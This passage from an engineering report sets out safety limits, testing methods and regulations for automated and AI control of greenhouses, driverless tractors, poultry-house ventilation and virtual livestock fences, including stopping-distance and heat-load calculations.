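The actions of staff and a controller can conflict without anyone noticing, as with the lamps at Great Lakes Greenhouses. In the example zone, the controller sets the irrigation and the grower sets the heating. If the grower raises the temperature by 2 °C to speed up the crop, the plants use more water, but the controller may still plan irrigation for the cooler greenhouse and leave the pots too dry.

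Yang, Shao and colleagues show a similar problem on their simulator. A novice operated one valve while the software operated the other nine controls. The novice's changes put the oxygen flow out of step with the other flows, and the plant became unstable. The software's model, as they describe it, sets the predicted effect of the operator's valve to zero, so the software can react to the operator's changes only after the measurements move. A farm controller could adjust in advance if it received the grower's planned changes.

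*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) distinguishes shared control, in which a driver continuously corrects the car's automation, from traded control, in which the driver takes over when necessary. Traded control suits a farm better, with either the farmer or the autopilot in full control of a setting at any one time, because if both adjust the same setpoint, the result won't show whether either one's choice was right.

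Each setting should therefore have one owner at a time, shown on the screen. If a grower changes a setting the controller owns, the grower becomes its owner until someone hands it back, and the software sends a reminder at the end of the shift. The filter should also apply its combination limits to the settings in force, whoever chose them. Then, when the grower's extra 2 °C raises the vapour pressure deficit above plan, the filter stops the controller from cutting the water.

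## Field machines and livestock houses

When the boiler failed in the example tomato zone, the grower had 92 minutes to keep the greenhouse from getting too cold. A tractor at 10 km/h travels 2.8 metres a second, and a crowded poultry house can become dangerously hot within minutes of its fans stopping. A farmer alerted by phone can't respond to either in time. The action envelope, filter and fallback still apply, but they have to work without human help, and some protection has to keep working when all the software has failed.

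### Limits for a moving machine

A field machine's envelope restricts where the machine goes as well as what it does. The figures below are illustrative limits for a tractor pulling a sprayer.

| Limit | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped boundary | The field edge, minus the stopping distance, the position error and the overhang of the boom | Stop, and stay stopped until a person has checked |
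| Speed | 10 km/h, or less when the cameras can't see far | Slow down |
| Slope | 10% | Reject the route before setting off |
| Obstacle distance | Enough room to stop before reaching a person | Stop |
| Spray dose | The rate on the product's label, and a total for the field | Shut the nozzles |
| Wind | The label's limit or the farm's own, whichever is lower | Shut the nozzles, also when the wind reading is old |

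Speed and spray also need a combination limit. The dose on the ground is the flow from the nozzles divided by the speed and the width of the boom:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{Q}{v\,w}$$

If a sprayer's flow is set to apply 200 litres per hectare at 10 km/h and the tractor slows to 5 km/h for an obstacle, the crop gets 400 litres per hectare, even though the speed and the flow are each within their limits. The filter has to reduce the flow as the tractor slows and shut the nozzles before it stops. A meter on the tank can enforce the total. For a 10-hectare field at 200 litres per hectare, it would cut off the spray after 2,000 litres.

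Unlike a greenhouse, a tractor can usually stop as a safe fallback. The exceptions need their own rules, because a tractor shouldn't stop halfway across a road or with its hot exhaust over dry stubble.

### Working out the stopping distance

On a downhill slope, a machine needs this distance to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\,(a-gs)}$$

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, a is the braking deceleration on level ground, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and s is the slope as a fraction. The table assumes a delay of one second and a deceleration of 3 m/s² on dry soil or 2 m/s² on wet soil. The last column also assumes that a person walks towards the machine at 1.6 m/s until it stops.

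| Speed | Stops within, dry and level | Stops within, wet and 10% downhill | Must detect the person at, wet and 10% downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 km/h (2 mph) | 1.0 m | 1.3 m | 4.3 m |
| 10 km/h | 4.1 m | 6.6 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 km/h | 10.7 m | 20.7 m | 31.0 m |

The slope limit matters because gravity cancels nearly all the braking on a wet 20% slope, so a tractor descending at 10 km/h would need over 100 metres to stop.

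The speed limit should also depend on how far away the machine can reliably detect a person. If dust cuts that distance to 10 metres, the highest safe speed is about 8 km/h on the wet slope and 14 km/h on dry, level ground. Engineers should measure the braking with the heaviest implement and a full tank, because the decelerations used here are assumed.

### Shadow testing the cameras

A tractor's obstacle detection can run in shadow mode while a person drives. The log shows how often the software would have braked for a weed or a shadow, whether it detected the people and animals the driver slowed down for, and how well it worked in dust, low sun and tall crops. False stops matter even though they hurt nobody, because an operator who has to restart the machine every ten minutes will be tempted to switch the detection off.

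The log can't show a person whom both the driver and the software missed. Finding those cases requires a second set of sensors and someone to review the recordings. Shadow testing also doesn't test the brakes or show how people behave around a driverless tractor.

People also cross a machine's path too rarely for shadow testing alone to show that it detects them reliably. Suppose someone crosses a tractor's path twice a week. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent encounters without a miss, or nearly three years. Even then, a tractor that missed one person in a hundred would miss about one a year. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take 29 years. Engineers therefore have to stage most of the encounters, using dummies that stand, crouch and lie half hidden in the crop, at different times of day.

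In a presentation to California's advisory committee on autonomous tractors, Shutske recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including performance data for each safety component, multi-season records of what the system "sees", engineering standards, and risk assessments that involve dealers and users. He also describes the lack of data as a chicken-and-egg problem.

### Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

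The commercial evidence consists mostly of reports that the machines are in use. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six electric Thorvald robots that treat 200 acres of Californian vineyard at night with ultraviolet lamps to suppress mildew. Each weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig. Nobody rides on them, but a person in the field controls them. The article gives no count of faults, emergency stops or near misses.

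Bhourji, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *MARTS*, tested a research robot arm that sprays single diseased leaves in a commercial tomato greenhouse in Abu Dhabi. In 12 runs along short stretches of row, it sprayed at 312 leaves and missed 24. It hit a neighbouring leaf with 6.1% of its sprays and used 71% less pesticide than spraying the whole crop. A person drove it between rows and lined it up at the start of each run.

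These results count only leaves that the software had identified as diseased, so they don't show how many diseased leaves it missed. The definition of a hit is also unclear. Bhourji and colleagues describe most of the misses as landing more than 25 mm from the centre of the lesion. But if the errors followed a bell curve with the average and spread they report, about a fifth of all sprays would land beyond 25 mm, not 8%.

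The robot's speed limits are probably its best safety feature. The base moved at 0.05 m/s during spraying, so it could stop within about 5 cm, and the arm moved at no more than 0.1 m/s. The pump also needs its own timer, as an irrigation valve does. It delivers 5.3 mL a second and the longest planned spray lasts one second, but if the "off" command failed, it could empty a 10-litre tank in about half an hour.

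### Robots that check the result

Ul Islam, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Agibot*, built a 4.6 kg robot that uses a camera to check the target after each action and tries again if the action seems to have failed. Its tasks were to drop a seed substitute into a container and to knock over a chosen plant. The software accepted a result only if several consecutive frames showed the same result.

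The robot failed at 21 of 650 actions in 25 runs without this check, and at 6 of 650 in 25 runs with it. The check made each run 63 to 80 seconds longer, or about 13%. The plants were 3D-printed and the course was a test bed with rails, so Ul Islam and colleagues don't claim that the robot would be this reliable in a field.

They also didn't log how often the check triggered a retry. This matters because a false report of failure leads to a second action, which does little harm when planting a seed but might when applying pesticide. A farm should limit the number of retries and count each one towards the plant's total dose.

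Dangerous actions need a check beforehand, because a later check can't undo the harm if a robot knocks over the wrong plant or a tractor hits someone. In the tomato greenhouse, 8 of the 24 misses happened because the leaf moved while the arm approached, and another check just before spraying could have caught them.

### ISO 18497 and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 18497:2024 is the international safety standard for partly automated and autonomous farm machinery. It replaced a single document from 2018 and has four parts covering design principles, obstacle protection systems, the zones in which a machine may operate autonomously, and methods of verification. A manufacturer that claims to follow it has to assess the risks, protect people from collisions, define the operating zone and show by testing or analysis that the protections work. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract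 refers to it. BSI's *ISO/NP 26604-1 Agricultural machinery and tractors* sets out the scope of a proposed, more specific standard for soil-working machines such as cultivators.

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is binding. It replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its main requirements for autonomous mobile machines resemble the safeguards for a bounded autopilot:

- The machine has to work inside an enclosed, protected zone, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it, or both.
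- A supervisor has to receive information and warnings from the machine. The remote supervisory function may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine can't operate without that function.
- A control system whose behaviour evolves as it learns must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine has to record data on safety-related decisions by its software, and the data has to remain available for a year.

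Safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour also need an assessment by an independent body, so a supplier's own test report isn't enough. Tractors have separate EU approval rules, in Regulation 167/2013, so a buyer should ask which law covers a driverless tractor and the implement behind it.

Neither text specifies how many encounters or seasons of testing a farm needs, and research so far offers little help. In late 2025, the *Agriculture* page of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy listed one demonstration project on farming but no safety guidance based on agricultural research.

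### Driverless tractors in California

California's rule, which dates from 1977, requires self-propelled equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*). The operator of a furrow-guided machine may be on the ground if the machine travels at no more than 2 mph and the operator stays within 10 feet of the controls, with a good view of the machine's course and of nearby workers. At 2 mph, a machine in the stopping-distance table stops in little more than a metre.

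Manufacturers have tried twice to get the rule changed. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board denied the first petition in May 2019. In August 2021, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, let two employers test a driverless tractor under set conditions for up to five years. The tractor's maker, Monarch, then asked the board to change the rule itself, and the board refused in 2022. The board told its staff to monitor the test results, but Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers in November 2025. The permission ran out in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

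It is less clear whether a driverless tractor may work in an empty field. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports a Cal/OSHA memo allowing it if no workers are in the danger zone. The Mendocino Voice reports the same interpretation from a county official but says that Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed it. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board noted, when it considered Monarch's petition, that state rules for autonomous vehicles on public roads don't cover farm equipment on private land.

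An advisory committee of manufacturers, growers, unions and researchers met three times, most recently in August 2025. *California Advocacy* (2025), from the manufacturers' association AEM, says the committee struggled to make progress and the board then signalled a restart. By the end of August 2026, the board had given no formal notice of a new rule. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026.

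A former representative of the winegrape growers told The Mendocino Voice that the process had reached an impasse because unions want data from Californian farms and the law prevents anyone from collecting it. The law does prevent this for unsupervised operation around workers, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from running the obstacle detection in shadow mode with a driver at the controls, or from staging encounters with dummies. Several seasons of such records would give the board more evidence than it has now, though they wouldn't prove that a driverless tractor is safe.

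### How fast a poultry house warms

In a livestock house, the danger comes from the animals' own heat. Suppose a closed house holds 2 kg broilers (chickens reared for meat) at 39 kg per square metre of floor. EU Directive 2007/43/EC allows this density if the house meets extra conditions. An equation published in 2002 by CIGR, the international commission for agricultural engineering, estimates a broiler's heat output in watts from its mass m in kilograms:

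$$10.62\,m^{0.75} = 10.62 \times 2^{0.75} \approx 17.9\ \text{W}$$

With 19.5 birds per square metre, that is about 348 watts. Roughly half of it warms the air, and the rest leaves the birds as moisture, mostly in their breath. If the house is 3 metres high and the fans stop, the air warms at

$$\frac{174}{1.2 \times 1005 \times 3} \approx 0.048\ \text{°C per second, or } 2.9\ \text{°C per minute}$$

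where 1.2 is the density of air in kg/m³ and 1005 its heat capacity in joules per kilogram per degree. This is the fastest case, because the litter and walls also absorb heat. If they slow the warming to a fifth of that rate, which is a guess, the temperature rises by 0.6 °C a minute. Going from 25 to 35 °C would then take between 3.5 and 17 minutes.

Humidity makes this worse, because chickens can't sweat and must pant to cool themselves. If the air starts at 25 °C and 60% humidity, the birds add enough moisture to saturate it in six or seven minutes, though warmer air can hold more. A bird that could lose no heat would warm by about 9 °C an hour. Chickens normally die when their body temperature rises by 5 or 6 °C, so many could die within 40 minutes.

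### A ventilation rate the AI can't lower

The same figures give a minimum ventilation rate. To keep the house within ΔT degrees of the outside air, each bird needs this much air per hour:

$$V = \frac{3600 \times 8.9}{1.2 \times 1005 \times \Delta T}$$

When it is over 30 °C outside in the shade, Directive 2007/43/EC requires houses stocked above 33 kg per square metre to be no more than 3 °C warmer inside than outside. That takes about 8.9 m³ of air per bird per hour. If it is 20 °C outside and the farm wants to keep the house below 25 °C, 5.3 m³ is enough.

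In cold weather, this formula can give a rate too low to maintain air quality. The directive also limits carbon dioxide in these houses to 3,000 parts per million. Based on CIGR's estimate of how much carbon dioxide the birds produce, staying below that limit takes about 1.3 m³ of fresh air per bird per hour. The minimum ventilation rate at any moment is the larger of the two results. This minimum constrains an AI controller in practice, because cutting ventilation is the easiest way to save heating fuel in winter.

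The AI may set the ventilation in a poultry house above the required minimum but never below it. Separate software should calculate the minimum from the age and number of birds and the outdoor temperature. A simple thermostat wired directly to the fans should turn them all on if the house gets too hot. In a house of 20,000 birds, the hot-weather minimum is 178,000 m³ an hour. If each fan moves 40,000 m³ an hour, that takes five fans, and the farm needs a sixth in case one fails.

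None of this helps in a power cut. A farmer who lives 25 minutes away would arrive too late, so the generator has to start automatically and be large enough to run the minimum ventilation. Vents that drop open when the power fails give some protection, though less on a hot, still day. The alarm needs its own sensor, battery and phone connection. It should respond to a loss of power or airflow, because waiting for the temperature to rise uses up several of the minutes available.

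EU law already requires much of this. Under Directive 98/58/EC, if animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must have a backup system that provides enough fresh air when the main one fails, and an alarm that warns of the breakdown. It must test the alarm regularly. It must also inspect essential automatic equipment at least once a day, along with any animals whose welfare depends on frequent human attention. For broilers, Directive 2007/43/EC requires two inspections a day. The 1998 directive sets no deadline for the backup to start, so the farm has to work one out for its own house. The most useful drill is to cut the mains power with staff present and check that the generator carries the full load.

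### Virtual fences

A virtual fence keeps animals inside a boundary on a map. Each animal wears a satellite-positioning collar that plays a warning sound near the boundary and gives a brief electric shock if the animal keeps going. Collars from the Norwegian company Nofence stop after three shocks, treat the animal as escaped and alert the farmer. The collar itself enforces this limit on total shocks, so the limit holds even if the software that draws the boundary makes a mistake.

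A welfare trial that compares the collars with an ordinary electric fence can show which is harder on the animals, but it can't show that either is free of stress. A trial with a fixed boundary also can't show how animals cope with a moving one.

An AI that moves the boundary to manage grazing could move it past a resting herd, suddenly leaving every animal on the wrong side. The envelope should therefore limit how far and how fast the boundary can move, and keep a route open to water. Even with a limit of three shocks per escape, a cow that strays ten times in a day could receive 30, so the farm needs a daily limit for each animal. Averages hide the worst cases, since in a herd of 50, an average of half a shock per cow per day could mean that one cow receives all 25.

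Stopping the shocks protects the animal but also lets it leave, so the farm still needs a physical fence beside a busy road or a cliff.

### Which criteria must be stricter

As in the greenhouse, each action and set of conditions needs separate approval, the software version must be frozen, and a named person must sign off. Other criteria need to change for field machines and livestock houses.

| Criterion | Field machine | Livestock house |
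|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | None, and a person inside the stopping distance counts even if nobody is hurt | None, and any proposal below the minimum ventilation counts |
| Clean record | Staged encounters, since too few happen naturally | Results from whole flocks, including the last hot week before slaughter |
| Fault drills | Real brakes, on the steepest permitted slope | A real power cut, with the generator under full load |
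| Manual takeover | An extra protection; the machine has to stop by itself | An extra protection; the backup has to start by itself |
| No worse than the farmer | Savings can't offset a higher risk of injury | Savings can't offset more deaths or suffering |

Fifteen clean spells of weather were enough to pass the greenhouse gate because the limits kept the possible loss small. Limits on spray or fuel can't make the worst outcome small when a tractor works near people. Where the law allows live trials, the first ones should therefore take place in a closed field with nobody in it, with a remote stop that doesn't go through the AI's software.

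A farm can start AI control of a poultry house when the birds are young. A bird weighing half a kilogram gives off about a third as much heat as one weighing 2 kg, so with the same number of birds, staff have nearly three times as long to respond if the house starts to overheat. Chicks are also easily chilled, so at that age the AI's action limits need a maximum ventilation rate as well as a minimum.
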